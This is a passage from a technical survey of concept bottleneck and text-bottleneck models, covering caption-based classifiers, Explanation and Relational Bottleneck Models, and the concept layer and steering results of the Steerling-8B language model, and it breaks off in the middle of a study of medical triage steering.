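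The choice of classifier made less difference. With the common words, an ordinary ResNet50 reached 17.0, and classifiers that are much more accurate on ImageNet reached between 18 and 19. A more accurate classifier still produces a flat list of words, which leaves out how they relate. If the list contains "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere", the language model has to guess which color belongs to which shape, even if it is instructed not to guess.

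*ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the structure in a system, inspired by CBMs, that describes what a large set of images has in common. A language model asks questions about a sample of ten images, a vision-language model answers them, and the language model condenses the answers into triples such as "desert, colour, golden yellow". CLIP then checks each triple against the whole set, and the system keeps it only if at least 80% of the images support it. If "golden yellow" fails, the system can fall back on "warm colour". The language model writes the final description from the remaining triples, which record what each property belongs to. But because the triples start as free-text answers, there is no fixed list of concepts whose detectors someone could test in advance.

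### Tracing a word to its detector

When a caption is built from detections, a developer can find the source of many errors. Kulkarni and colleagues printed several failures, including "The furry road is in the furry cat." Each content word comes from a particular region and classifier, so the developer can check whether the detector mistook something else for a cat or the "furry" classifier responded to the road. Tracing errors this way isn't perfect, because the counts from Flickr and Google could override a weak detection.

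Developers can also replace the detector. Given a photograph of a teddy bear at a table, Lu and colleagues' system wrote about a person with a sandwich when its detector could recognise only people and sandwiches. With a detector that recognised teddy bears, it wrote "A teddy bear sitting on a table with a plate of food." *nocaps* (2018), which tests captions on objects missing from the caption training data, gave the same system a detector with 601 classes so that it could name those objects.

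Lu and colleagues also required captions to mention what the detector had found. They removed eight kinds of object from the caption training data and used an F1 score to measure how accurately the system mentioned them. Requiring captions to mention the top two detected concepts raised the average score from 53.2 to 70.3, and the score for tennis rackets from 19.0 to 74.8. This resembles an intervention in a CBM, since a person can require the description to mention the racket without retraining the system.

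The link between a sentence and the concept scores is weaker when a general language model writes the sentence. A reader can check whether "dog" and "grass" were on the list that GPT-4o-mini received, and with what scores. But only the prompt keeps the model from adding words, and a sentence can go beyond the list even without new nouns or verbs. If the list contains "dog", "ball" and "chase", all three words in "the dog chases the ball" have a source, but no detector found that the dog was the one chasing.

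## Text as the intermediate step

When a language model writes a description from concept scores, the text comes last and can include details that the scores don't contain. Some researchers instead put the text before the prediction, using one network to describe the input in words and a second to make the prediction from that description. If the second network receives nothing else, a reader can see its entire input.

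### Sentences that justify a decision

The first systems to explain image classifications in free text still wrote the text after classifying the image. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a model to write, for example, that a bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. An ordinary caption might mention only the white neck and black back, which also fit a Laysan albatross.

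An image classifier that identified 84% of birds correctly passed visual features and a predicted species to a text generator, which wrote a sentence from both. The generator learned to reproduce human descriptions of the photographs. It also received a reward for each sentence it wrote, equal to the probability that a separate text classifier gave to the right species based on that sentence. The text classifier identified the species correctly from only 22% of new human sentences, partly because a description such as "a white bird with grey wings" fits several species.

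During training, the generator could earn this reward only by putting information about the species into words. When the model is in use, however, the image classifier chooses the species before the generator starts, so deleting "red eye" from the sentence would not change the prediction. The classifier might have recognised the grebe by the water around it instead. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged this, and distinguished justification, which describes how visible evidence fits a decision, from introspection, which describes how the model reached that decision.

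The sentence can also be wrong about the photograph. If most cardinals have black faces, the generator can learn to mention a black face whenever the predicted species is a cardinal. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) therefore added a "phrase-critic". The system generates 100 candidate sentences, looks for each phrase in the image, and picks the fluent sentence whose phrases fit best. The team trained the critic on human sentences in which they had swapped a detail, such as "yellow belly" for "yellow beak". The critic makes the chosen sentence more likely to be true of the bird, but it doesn't connect the sentence to the classifier's decision.

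*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) uses the term causal faithfulness for cases where a model's prediction depends on the explanation it generated. At a minimum, the model must write the explanation before it predicts.

### Explanation Bottleneck Models

In *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024) introduce XBM, which has an image encoder, a text generator that describes the encoded image, and a classifier that predicts the class from that description. They took the encoder and generator from BLIP, a ready-made captioning model, and trained all three parts together on class labels, without human explanations.

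This kind of training needs small adjustments, but choosing one word over another is all-or-nothing. During training, XBM therefore passes on a weighted blend of possible words at each position, so that the classification error can be used to adjust the text generator. After training, it writes ordinary words.

With only the classification error to guide it, the generator soon stops writing language. For a photograph of a lynx it produced "when when when when". Yamaguchi and Nishida prevented this with a second term in the loss:

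loss = *L*(label) − λ log *p*(*e*₀ | *x*).

Here *e*₀ is the caption that an unmodified copy of BLIP generates for image *x*, and *p* is the probability that the generator being trained assigns to that caption. The term, weighted by λ = 0.1, keeps the generator close to its original language. The trained model described the lynx as a "furry feline" with one paw on the ground, while the original BLIP generated "cat". But the term rewards resemblance to BLIP's captions, so it can't correct details that BLIP gets wrong.

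| Model | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, fine-tuned | 83.5% | 65.2% |
| Label-free CBM with GPT-3 concepts | 77.7% | 64.3% |
| Original BLIP captions and image features | 68.0% | 56.0% |
| XBM without the second loss term | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| XBM | 81.0% | 67.8% |

On ImageNet, the version that wrote gibberish was only about one point less accurate than the full model. It did so well because the classifier in all three of the bottom rows also receives the encoded image, which in CBM terms is a side channel. When Yamaguchi and Nishida trained XBM with a classifier that read only the text, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.8% to 18.3%.

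Replacing BLIP with LLaVA, a better captioner, nearly closed this gap. The text-only version reached 73.7%, compared with 74.4% for the version that also used image features. This result makes a much stronger case for treating the text as an explanation, but the training doesn't prevent the generator from writing the class name itself. Text such as "this is a lynx" would make classification easy without telling the reader why the image was classified that way.

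Yamaguchi and Nishida also replaced the bird descriptions in the version of XBM that uses BLIP and image features. Random words lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 44.4%, and human descriptions raised it to 82.2%. They take this as evidence that the prediction depends largely on the explanation. The explanation clearly matters to some extent, but the model still identified 44% of birds from 200 species when given random words, so it must also rely heavily on the image features. Random words are also unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and could disrupt its predictions even if it normally made little use of the text. A better test would be to swap in a fluent description of a different species.

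### Caption Bottleneck Models

Caption Bottleneck Models, which Cagliyan and colleagues presented in 2026, remove the side channel and don't train the captioner. The method has four steps.

1. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, writes five captions for each image (three for ImageNet). Its prompt has a checklist of attributes suited to the collection, such as colour, shape and texture, and discourages it from naming the class. The captions differ because the team varies the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words.
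2. A program searches the captions for class names and broader group names and replaces them with a neutral phrase such as "the object".
3. A text classifier, RoBERTa, learns to predict the class from single captions. For a new image, it averages the class scores over all the captions.
4. After training, a program finds the phrases that mattered by deleting them. If the score for the right class is 6.0 with "red eye" in the caption and 4.5 without it, the phrase gets 1.5 points.

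To save time, the program in the last step tests only phrases that a quicker, gradient-based estimate marks as promising. It then groups phrases with similar meanings and adds up their points to rank the concepts for each class. A phrase worth 0.5 points in each of 40 captions (20 in total) therefore outranks one worth 3 points in each of five (15 in total). The program uses only training images that the classifier got right, so the lists don't show which phrases led to its mistakes.

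The table compares the model with others on the bird dataset and ImageNet. PS-CBM shares some concepts between classes, and HybridCBM adds learned concepts to a fixed list.

| Model | What the final classifier receives | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | Concept scores | 58.6% | 67.5% |
| LaBo | Concept scores | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| VLG-CBM | Concept scores | 68.0% | 65.7% |
| PS-CBM | Concept scores | 70.1% | 74.0% |
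| HybridCBM | Concept scores | 84.3% | 83.7% |
| Tapli and colleagues | Concept scores | 86.7% | 81.6% |
| XBM | Text and image features | 81.0% | 67.8% |
| Caption Bottleneck Model | Text only | 76.9% | 73.9% |

The first four models use an older type of image encoder than the next two, which explains much of the difference between those groups. The caption model falls between them, even though its classifier never receives an image. Its results vary widely by subject. On 101 kinds of food it scored 93.7%, ahead of HybridCBM's 92.6%, but on 102 kinds of flower it scored 84.2%, ten points behind even the label-free CBM. Dishes may be easier to tell apart in words than flowers are.

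A person can correct this model by editing the caption. Cagliyan and colleagues simulated this on the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong in each collection. They added the top-ranked phrase for the true class to every caption and reran the classifier. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% on the birds, from 60.6% to 72.8% on the flowers, and from 62.3% to 75.2% on a collection of 100 everyday classes.

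These gains of 12 to 14 points are weaker evidence than they seem. The program picked each phrase because deleting it lowered the score for the correct class, so adding it should raise that score. The program also used the right answer to choose the phrase and didn't check that the phrase was true of the photograph, whereas a birdwatcher who doesn't know the species can only add what is visible. Almost half the difficult birds were still misidentified after such a strong hint, which is more surprising than the gains.

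### Predicting from summaries of documents and records

Some related methods take text as input. The Text Bottleneck Model asks a language model for concepts such as "service" or "food quality" in restaurant reviews, scores every review on them, and fits a simple predictor to the scores. As *ClinStructor* (2025) describes it, the method then looks at the examples with the largest errors, asks for more concepts, and repeats. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), the Text Bottleneck Model needs several GPT-4 queries per text, which limited its tests to about 250 texts per collection. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) has a language model write its features as plain-language rubrics and check them against the raw text. Both methods still produce a list of scores for each text, although a language model chooses what to score.

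In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) use part of the document itself as the intermediate text. One model extracts a snippet, and a separate classifier is trained only on the snippets. They consider the snippets faithful explanations, however complex the classifier is, because the snippets are its only input. The same argument applies to captions, although a caption, unlike an extracted snippet, can contain invented details.

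*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) uses one language model to summarise what a student knows from the student's past answers, and another to predict the student's answers to new questions from that summary alone. Given correct descriptions of simulated students, GPT-4o predicted 98% of their answers. Writing a correct description is much harder than predicting from one. One simulated student could not divide, made mistakes with negative numbers and with the number 6, and forgot to carry when adding. A trained summariser identified the trouble with division and negative numbers, but it reported difficulty multiplying by "6 or 7" and described the student's addition favourably without mentioning the carrying.

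Berthon and van der Schaar train the summariser by rewarding summaries that lead to accurate predictions. *TimeSRL* (2026), which predicts mental-health outcomes from behavioural data, uses a similar reward to train a single model that writes the summary and then predicts from it. *TimeSRL* argues that summaries with distortions or missing context will support fewer correct predictions and so receive less reward. That is plausible, but a false summary can still lead to accurate predictions. If the summary step came to use "restless" for some numerical pattern unrelated to restlessness, and the prediction step learned to interpret it that way, the reward would reinforce this use.

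### Is a caption bottleneck free of leakage?

Cagliyan and colleagues describe their design as "leakage-free" by construction, and it does block several routes through which information leaks in other concept models. The classifier has no access to image features. The captioner stays frozen, so the class labels can't influence what it writes. Text also lacks the fine numerical differences, such as a "black wing" score of 0.71 instead of 0.70, that can carry extra information.

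But the captioner is a large, opaque network that may well recognise the species, and removing the name from the caption doesn't remove the effects of that recognition on the other words. Suppose people tend to call cardinals "crimson" and other equally red birds "red". A captioner trained on their writing may do the same once it has recognised a cardinal. The classifier then learns to associate "crimson" with cardinals, so deleting the word lowers the score, and "crimson feathers" goes to the top of the list of concepts. A reader would conclude that the shade of red identified the bird, when the captioner had identified it by other means and used "crimson" as a result.

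A caption can easily carry such signals. Eight choices between two synonyms allow 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own. A frozen captioner is unlikely to use a systematic code like this, because its training didn't reward one for this task. But information can leak without a systematic code, as Mahinpei and colleagues showed with concept scores from a network never trained on the task.

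Researchers who work on text had already raised this objection. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) reports that writing an explanation first and predicting from it alone lowered accuracy on this task by only about 0.25%. In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) give an unflattering reason why such systems can work so well. The first model must already have worked out the right answer to explain it, and people phrase explanations differently for each of the three answers. If explanations for "neither" often begin with "just because", the second model can predict the answer from those opening words and ignore the rest.

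Their system writes one explanation for each possible answer, and a second model chooses among them. They also train the second model to prefer the right explanation to others with the same phrasing but taken from different examples, so that its choice has to depend on the content. A captioner could similarly write a case for each of several candidate species, but it would need the list of candidates in advance.

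*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a similar failure in models that select snippets. A selector might classify a text as negative because of the word "Iran" but pass only the word "disappointed" to the second model, which makes the prediction. The explanation is faithful in the narrow sense that the second model does base its prediction on "disappointed", but it hides the real reason, which is the word "Iran".

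Captioners can also invent details. A captioner that recognises a black tern may write "black wings" even if the wings are out of view. The species-wide labels for the birds have the same problem. Cagliyan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge whether their model's concepts were associated with the right class, and it judged that 92% were. That test can't detect invented details like these, because black wings are associated with black terns whether or not the image shows them.

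Deleting or inserting a phrase shows what the text classifier uses, but not why the captioner wrote the phrase. The leakage scores developed for CBMs don't settle this either, because they compare each predicted concept with its true value, and a caption has no fixed set of true values. A developer could test this directly by rewriting all the captions in a small, standard vocabulary and measuring how much accuracy drops, or by recolouring the wings in a photograph and checking whether the caption changes to match. Researchers can look for the cause more directly with tools that read a captioner's internal activity.

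### Keeping relations, and testing the text by swapping it

A caption can state which colour belongs to which shape, but a reader then has to work out which parts of a long text mattered. Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, use a more structured kind of text. A vision-language model looks at the image and a question and writes up to five relations, such as "pancake, is on, plate", each with an importance score from 0 to 1. It then answers the question without the image. For each relation *r*ₖ, it calculates the probability of every possible next word *w*, and combines them as

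*p*(*w*) ∝ ∏ₖ *p*(*w* | *r*ₖ, question)^*s*ₖ,

where the *s*ₖ are the importance scores after a softmax. A word needs reasonable support from all the relations, because one very low probability pulls down the whole product. The importance scores are less informative than they look. In the pancake example the model gave 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85, which the softmax turns into nearly equal weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32.

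Yamaguchi and Nishida tested whether answers depend on the text by replacing it with relations or reasoning from a stronger model, and then with text written for other examples. They compared their design with a plain list of concepts and with chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out its reasoning but still has the image when it answers. The table gives accuracy on questions about photographs, using Qwen3-VL-8B.

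| Intermediate text | Image available for the answer | Own text | Stronger model's text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Yes | 52.0% | 55.7% | 26.1% |
| List of concepts | No | 46.7% | 48.2% | 24.1% |
| Relations | No | 55.0% | 59.3% | 12.4% |

Yamaguchi and Nishida conclude from the last column that chain-of-thought answers rely only weakly on the written reasoning. But with unrelated text, the list of concepts did almost as well, even though that design answers without the image. Its 24.1% must come from guessing, helped by the wording of the questions. The last column therefore can't distinguish a model that uses the image from one that guesses well. Excluding the image guarantees that the answer doesn't depend on it directly, without the need for a swapping test.

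The guarantee comes with lower accuracy. The same model answered 60.7% of the questions correctly when it worked directly from the image, without writing intermediate text. The loss was sometimes much greater for captioning. InternVL3.5-8B scored 52.9 on CIDEr when it captioned images directly and 19.0 when it wrote captions from its own relations, although Qwen3-VL-8B lost almost nothing.

### What images lose when reduced to text

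Kodathala and Vunnam (2025), in *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, had a model describe 150 generated images and then made new images from the descriptions. By their measures, 99.3% of the new images differed substantially from the originals in appearance, and 91.5% had lost much of their structure. This is weak evidence about how much the descriptions left out, because an image generator produces a different picture each time even from the same text.

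Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, gave a more useful measure of how much information is lost when a caption replaces an image. They wrote about 33,000 multiple-choice questions on 657 images, roughly 50 per image, and removed those that a language model could guess from the question alone. Vision-language models then answered from the images, and a separate language model answered from captions those models had written. GPT-5 got about 98% right from the images, and the language model scored about nine points lower using GPT-5's captions. The drop was 9 to 16 points across the strong commercial models and 11 to 32 points across the open models.

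GPT-5's score from the images is probably inflated because it helped write and check the questions, and some of the drop may come from the language model that read the captions. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may write better captions. Still, a model can recognize a detail in an image, such as a raised tail, and leave it out of its caption. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B were only 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but their captions' scores were 17.2 points apart.

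The loss also depends on the subject. GPT-5's captions lost 5 points on shopping pages, 11 on everyday photographs and 14 on scenes for robots, where questions often concern positions and actions. Lengthening captions from about 21 words to 317 raised scores by 34 points on average, but extending them to 471 words added less than half a point.

When Yang and colleagues gave the models a list of aspects to cover, scores fell in 23 of 25 categories, because the models tended to write only a few words for each aspect. Cagliyan and colleagues also prompt their captioner with a checklist. Theirs is tailored to each collection and may work better, but if the captioner also writes only a few words per item, it will leave out much of what free text was supposed to add.

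## Concept layers built into generative models

Using a caption as an intermediate step between an image and an answer leaves the captioning model unexplained. Some researchers have therefore built the concept layer into the model that generates the image or text, so that a person can read and change the concept scores behind an output.

A generative model has to determine far more than a classifier does. A bird classifier chooses among 200 species, and 112 attributes may be enough for that. A model that draws the bird must also determine its pose, the light, the branch and the colour of every pixel, and two photographs can match on all 112 attributes while differing in all of these. A language model has the same problem at every word. "Tenancy law" describes a whole paragraph about a landlord, but the paragraph needs "deposit" in one position, "within" in the next and a comma in another.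 If the model received only concept scores, and those scores stayed the same across the paragraph, it would have to give any given word the same probability in every position.

### Unnamed concepts beside the named ones

*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (2024) solves this by giving the generator unnamed units as well. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the design as

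*x* → (*c*, *u*) → *y*,

where *c* holds the scores of the named concepts, *u* holds the unnamed units, and the output *y* depends on both. The unnamed units are a side channel like those in some classifiers, but a generator can hardly do without one.

If the unnamed units of a face generator also encode the smile, switching "smiling" off leaves the smile in place. Training therefore includes an orthogonality loss, which pushes the unnamed embeddings toward right angles with the named ones. This makes it harder for the unnamed embeddings to duplicate named concepts but, as in classifiers, doesn't rule it out. The 2024 paper adds the layer to three families of image generator and reports that steering through it outperformed every alternative tested, in some cases by a factor of ten.

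Those generators had to learn with the concept layer in place. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds one to a generator that is already trained. Its concept-bottleneck autoencoder (CB-AE) converts the generator's activations at one point in the network into concept scores and an unnamed vector, then reconstructs the activations from both. The generator stays frozen, and the method needs no real photographs and few or no human labels. On faces and birds, it improved on earlier work by about 25% on average and trained 4 to 15 times faster.

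*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* extended the idea to text. Its generating version (CB-LLM) places a concept layer and an unnamed layer side by side, just before the model outputs the next word. Training adjusts the unnamed layer until a small classifier can no longer recover the concepts from it. Without this step, turning a concept up has much less effect on the text. The classifying version matched ordinary language models and sometimes beat them. But the concepts were narrow. Those for a collection of news stories, for example, were categories such as world, sport, business and technology. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists far too small for a general language model.

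### How Steerling-8B divides a word's score

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones. It is a diffusion language model, trained on texts with a random share of the tokens (words or pieces of words) hidden, which it learns to restore. To write, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, beginning with those it can predict most confidently.

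For each position, 32 layers compute a hidden state *h*, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes *h* straight to its output layer. Steerling-8B first writes it as a sum of three parts:

*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*.

Each named concept *i* has a score *kᵢ* between 0 and 1 and a learned vector *Kᵢ*, and *k̂* is the sum of all the *kᵢKᵢ*. The unnamed part *û* has the same form. The residual, *ε* = *h* − *k̂* − *û*, is whatever the concepts leave over. The output layer has a vector *W_y* for each token *y*, and the token's score, or logit, is

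*ℓ_y* = *k̂* · *W_y* + *û* · *W_y* + *ε* · *W_y*.

The first term splits further into one product, *kᵢKᵢ* · *W_y*, for each concept. Suppose the model is choosing between "lease" and "contract", with these invented numbers:

| Part | Adds to "lease" | Adds to "contract" |
|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Other named concepts | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Residual | 0.4 | 0.5 |
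| Total | 3.6 | 3.2 |

"Lease" leads "contract" by 0.4 because the tenancy law concept adds 1.2 to its lead and everything else together subtracts 0.8. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at a position, so a full table has at most 160 concept rows.

The residual is defined to make the three parts add up exactly to *h*, so the output layer receives the same vector it would have received without a concept layer. Any set of vectors, with any names attached, would give an equally exact split. Whether the concepts matter depends on how training shapes them and how little it leaves to the residual. To keep the model from relying too heavily on the residual, the training program drops it at random, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later.

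An earlier design, described by Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had no residual. It passed only *k̂* + *û* to the output layer, which forced every prediction through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs in a model of about 1.5 billion parameters and kept the residual. Without it, the model got about 31% of questions right on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest of four endings, against 36% with it. Guessing gives 25%, so the stricter design lost nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

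### From a label on a passage to a score for each word

For the main training run, Madsen and colleagues cut the text into passages of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. They labelled each passage with the concepts that occur somewhere in it, but did not label individual words.

The model combines a concept's scores at the individual tokens into a probability for the whole passage, as Fang and colleagues did with the regions of a photograph. If three tokens score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 78%. If the passage is labeled as containing the concept, training raises all three scores, but it raises the highest most, because a small increase in the 0.7 raises the passage's probability three times as much as the same increase in the 0.1. The model gradually learns to link the concept to particular words, even though the label applies to the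 whole passage.

For a concept without a label, every score has to be tiny, since 150 scores of 0.01 also combine to 78%. The loss treats an unlabelled concept as absent, even when the labeller overlooked it. The loss also doesn't depend on which word has the high score, so a high score on a comma reduces it as much as one on "landlord".

Concept scores are unreliable early in training, and learning to predict words could make them encode other information, as joint training did in the bird models. *k̂* was therefore replaced with the vector given by the true labels, every time at first and then half the time. This replacement was phased out during mid-training, a second stage of 150 billion tokens after the main 1.2 trillion, because true labels are not available when the model is in use. Two more losses apply to the unnamed part, *û*. One trains it to match the part of *h* that the labelled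 concepts don't account for, and the other penalises correlation between *û* and *k̂*.

### Building and checking the concept list

The training corpus has about 11 billion passages. Labelling each one by hand for 33,732 concepts, at the four cents a label that face attributes cost in 2009, would come to some $15 trillion. Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to do the work with other models:

1. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, read 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents and gave each one 10 to 15 short tags on its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
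2. A program grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters. Mistral rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and the team discarded about 17,000 clusters.
3. Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Repeated merging of near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts, to which the team added some 130 labels for tone, demographic references and safety-related content.
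4. A smaller model learned from 2.3 million of the tagged passages to assign the concepts, and then labelled the whole corpus.

A judging model rated the concepts' relevance on a scale from 1 to 5. The average fell from 3.50 for concepts derived directly from a passage's tags to 2.94 for those assigned by the smaller model. Madsen and colleagues counted any score of 2 or higher as a success, although a 2 means only that the concept is minimally present. Their human raters scored matched samples about 0.4 points higher than the judging model did.

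A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so the team also tested the names on people. Nine people took part, and typically three of them judged each of 100 concepts, seeing only a list of words that were unusually common in its passages. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and noise in 17%. They also wrote their own names for the lists. Eight people then rated several names for each of 34 concepts without knowing where the names came from:

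| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The Atlas names did well, but Mistral had an advantage because it named each cluster from 50 to 100 tags, while the people had only a word list. The study also covered only 34 concepts, or 0.1% of the library. More importantly, it tested whether a name suits a set of words, not whether Steerling-8B's score for "tenancy law" rises when a text is about tenancy law.

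Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model, reports an AUC of 96.2% for distinguishing texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. A detector with an AUC this high can still raise many false alarms when the concept is rare.

### Capability and scaling

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, all trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

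| Model | Base version, average of seven tests | Instruction-tuned version, average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version of Steerling-8B, which continues text, is about 11% below the average of its peers. The instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to answer requests, is about 26% below. The peers are old and weak by the standards of late 2026.

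The table doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on Steerling-8B's scores, because it includes no otherwise identical model without the layer. Some of the gap has other causes. The main training run contained little mathematics and code, and for much of it the program hid so many tokens that the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, began to fall halfway through. Mid-training partly corrected these problems, raising the MMLU score by 17 points and the score on school mathematics problems from 14% to 44%.

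The team made a better comparison by training smaller models in pairs, with and without the concept layer, across three orders of magnitude of computation. They fitted the best loss at each amount of computation *C* with a power law, *L*(*C*) = *aC*^α. For ordinary left-to-right models, α was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them, so ten times the computation lowered the loss by about 13% and 15% respectively. For diffusion models, α was −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability imposes a small penalty that stays fixed with scale.

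The researchers acknowledge that the steeper slopes are partly an artefact. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest one and 4% in Steerling-8B. This handicaps the small models, which makes performance seem to improve unusually fast as model size increases. A straight extrapolation of the power law predicted a loss of 2.25 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72. A more flexible formula, which includes a lower limit on the loss, predicted 2.61. The paired experiments are good evidence that the performance penalty doesn't grow sharply at the sizes tested, but those sizes are all well below 8 billion parameters.

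The team's measures of interpretability also improved with scale. Larger models detected concepts more accurately, had less correlation between their named and unnamed parts, and based more of each prediction on concepts. These trends were noisy, and computation alone explained between half and three quarters of the variation among models.

### How much of a prediction the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of a token's score that comes from concepts as

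(|*k̂* · *W_y*| + |*û* · *W_y*|) / (|*k̂* · *W_y*| + |*û* · *W_y*| + |*ε* · *W_y*|).

For "lease" in the example, the named concepts add 2.1, the unnamed ones 1.1 and the residual 0.4, so the share is 3.2 / 3.6, or 89%. The averages for Steerling-8B are similar:

| | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named and unnamed concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
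| Residual | 14.9% | 12.4% | 10.7% |
| Correlation penalty (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The concept share pools the 33,732 concepts that have names from Atlas with the 101,196 that don't, so it can't show how much of a prediction a reader could follow by name. One experiment suggests that the unnamed concepts matter a good deal. In the smaller test model, replacing the full table of unnamed vectors with a compressed one, about a fifteenth of the size at Steerling's scale, lowered the share from about 90% to 80%, although the named concepts were the same. Removing the residual makes the share 100% by definition, as it did in the weaker model that the team rejected.

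Because the formula uses absolute values, the concepts' share can also be high when their contributions cancel out. If the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 91%, even though the residual supplies the whole net score. It is unclear how often this happens. Comparing a token with its closest alternative, as in the table for "lease" and "contract", would be more informative than a share of the total.

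Guide Labs tested this more directly by deleting the residual from the trained model, which changed the results on several standard benchmarks only slightly. This is consistent with training in which the residual was sometimes missing, and it suggests that the model doesn't rely mainly on the residual. But the deletion leaves all the unnamed concepts in place. The test also measured only benchmark scores, and a model can still pick the best of four answers when its free text has become noticeably worse.

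### Names without force

A short forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to any training on concept labels. It calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. It warns that the model could look interpretable while the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. For instance, Steerling-8B could score "tenancy law" correctly in every passage to lower the concept loss, but choose its words using the unnamed concepts and the residual.

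A high detection score doesn't rule this out, because it would be just as high in that case. The additive design partly addresses the problem. Lowering the tenancy score in the example to zero subtracts exactly 1.8 from "lease" and 0.6 from "contract", which puts "contract" ahead. The concept therefore affects the output at that step, provided the program keeps the residual at its old value. If it recalculated the residual from *h*, the residual would absorb the change and the output would stay the same.

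The best evidence on whether a concept's effect matches its name comes from the concept vectors. For each concept, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens whose scores its vector raises most, and used a language model to rate how well they fitted the concept's name. The average was 3.73 out of 5 after pretraining, although no loss in that stage had linked concepts to particular words. The likely reason is that the program kept inserting the vectors of the labelled concepts, so each vector came to raise the scores of words common in its concept's passages. When the team phased out these insertions during the pretraining of a smaller model, the rating stalled at about 2.6, compared with 3.7 when the insertions continued half the time.

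Guide Labs also points to steering. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested 100 concepts on 20 prompts each. A language model judged how strongly the target concept appeared in the text, and its average score rose from 0.015 without steering to 0.783 with it. The score for text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Madsen and colleagues later ran a similar test on 72 concepts, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 2:

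| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering produced more of the concept than a prompt did, but the text was much worse. On the team's combined measure, the harmonic mean, the prompt scored 1.156 and the best steering result scored 1.148.

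These results show that people can control the model through its concept vectors, but they are weaker evidence of what the concepts do in ordinary, unsteered text. To steer towards a concept, the program adds its vector to the hidden state in many layers before the concept layer, much as researchers steer models that have no concept layer. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active under this steering, however strong it was. The team then trained the model on about 400 million tokens with word-level labels, rewarding it for activating an injected concept and for choosing words typical of that concept. Part of the later success therefore comes from training the model to respond to steering, and isn't evidence of what the same concepts were doing when nobody injected them.

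### Steering a medical triage task

In March 2026, an independent group, Basu, Patel and colleagues, tested whether concept steering could correct real mistakes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, they gave Steerling-8B 400 patient vignettes and messages, 144 of which described a hazard such as an allergic emergency or a dangerous drug combination. The model flagged 51 of the 144.

The steering results come from the 200 vignettes that a physician had written, among which the model had missed 85 hazards and caught 47. For each case, the team chose the 20 concepts whose scores differed most between caught and missed hazards, and set them to fixed values. The most successful setting was zero:

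| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
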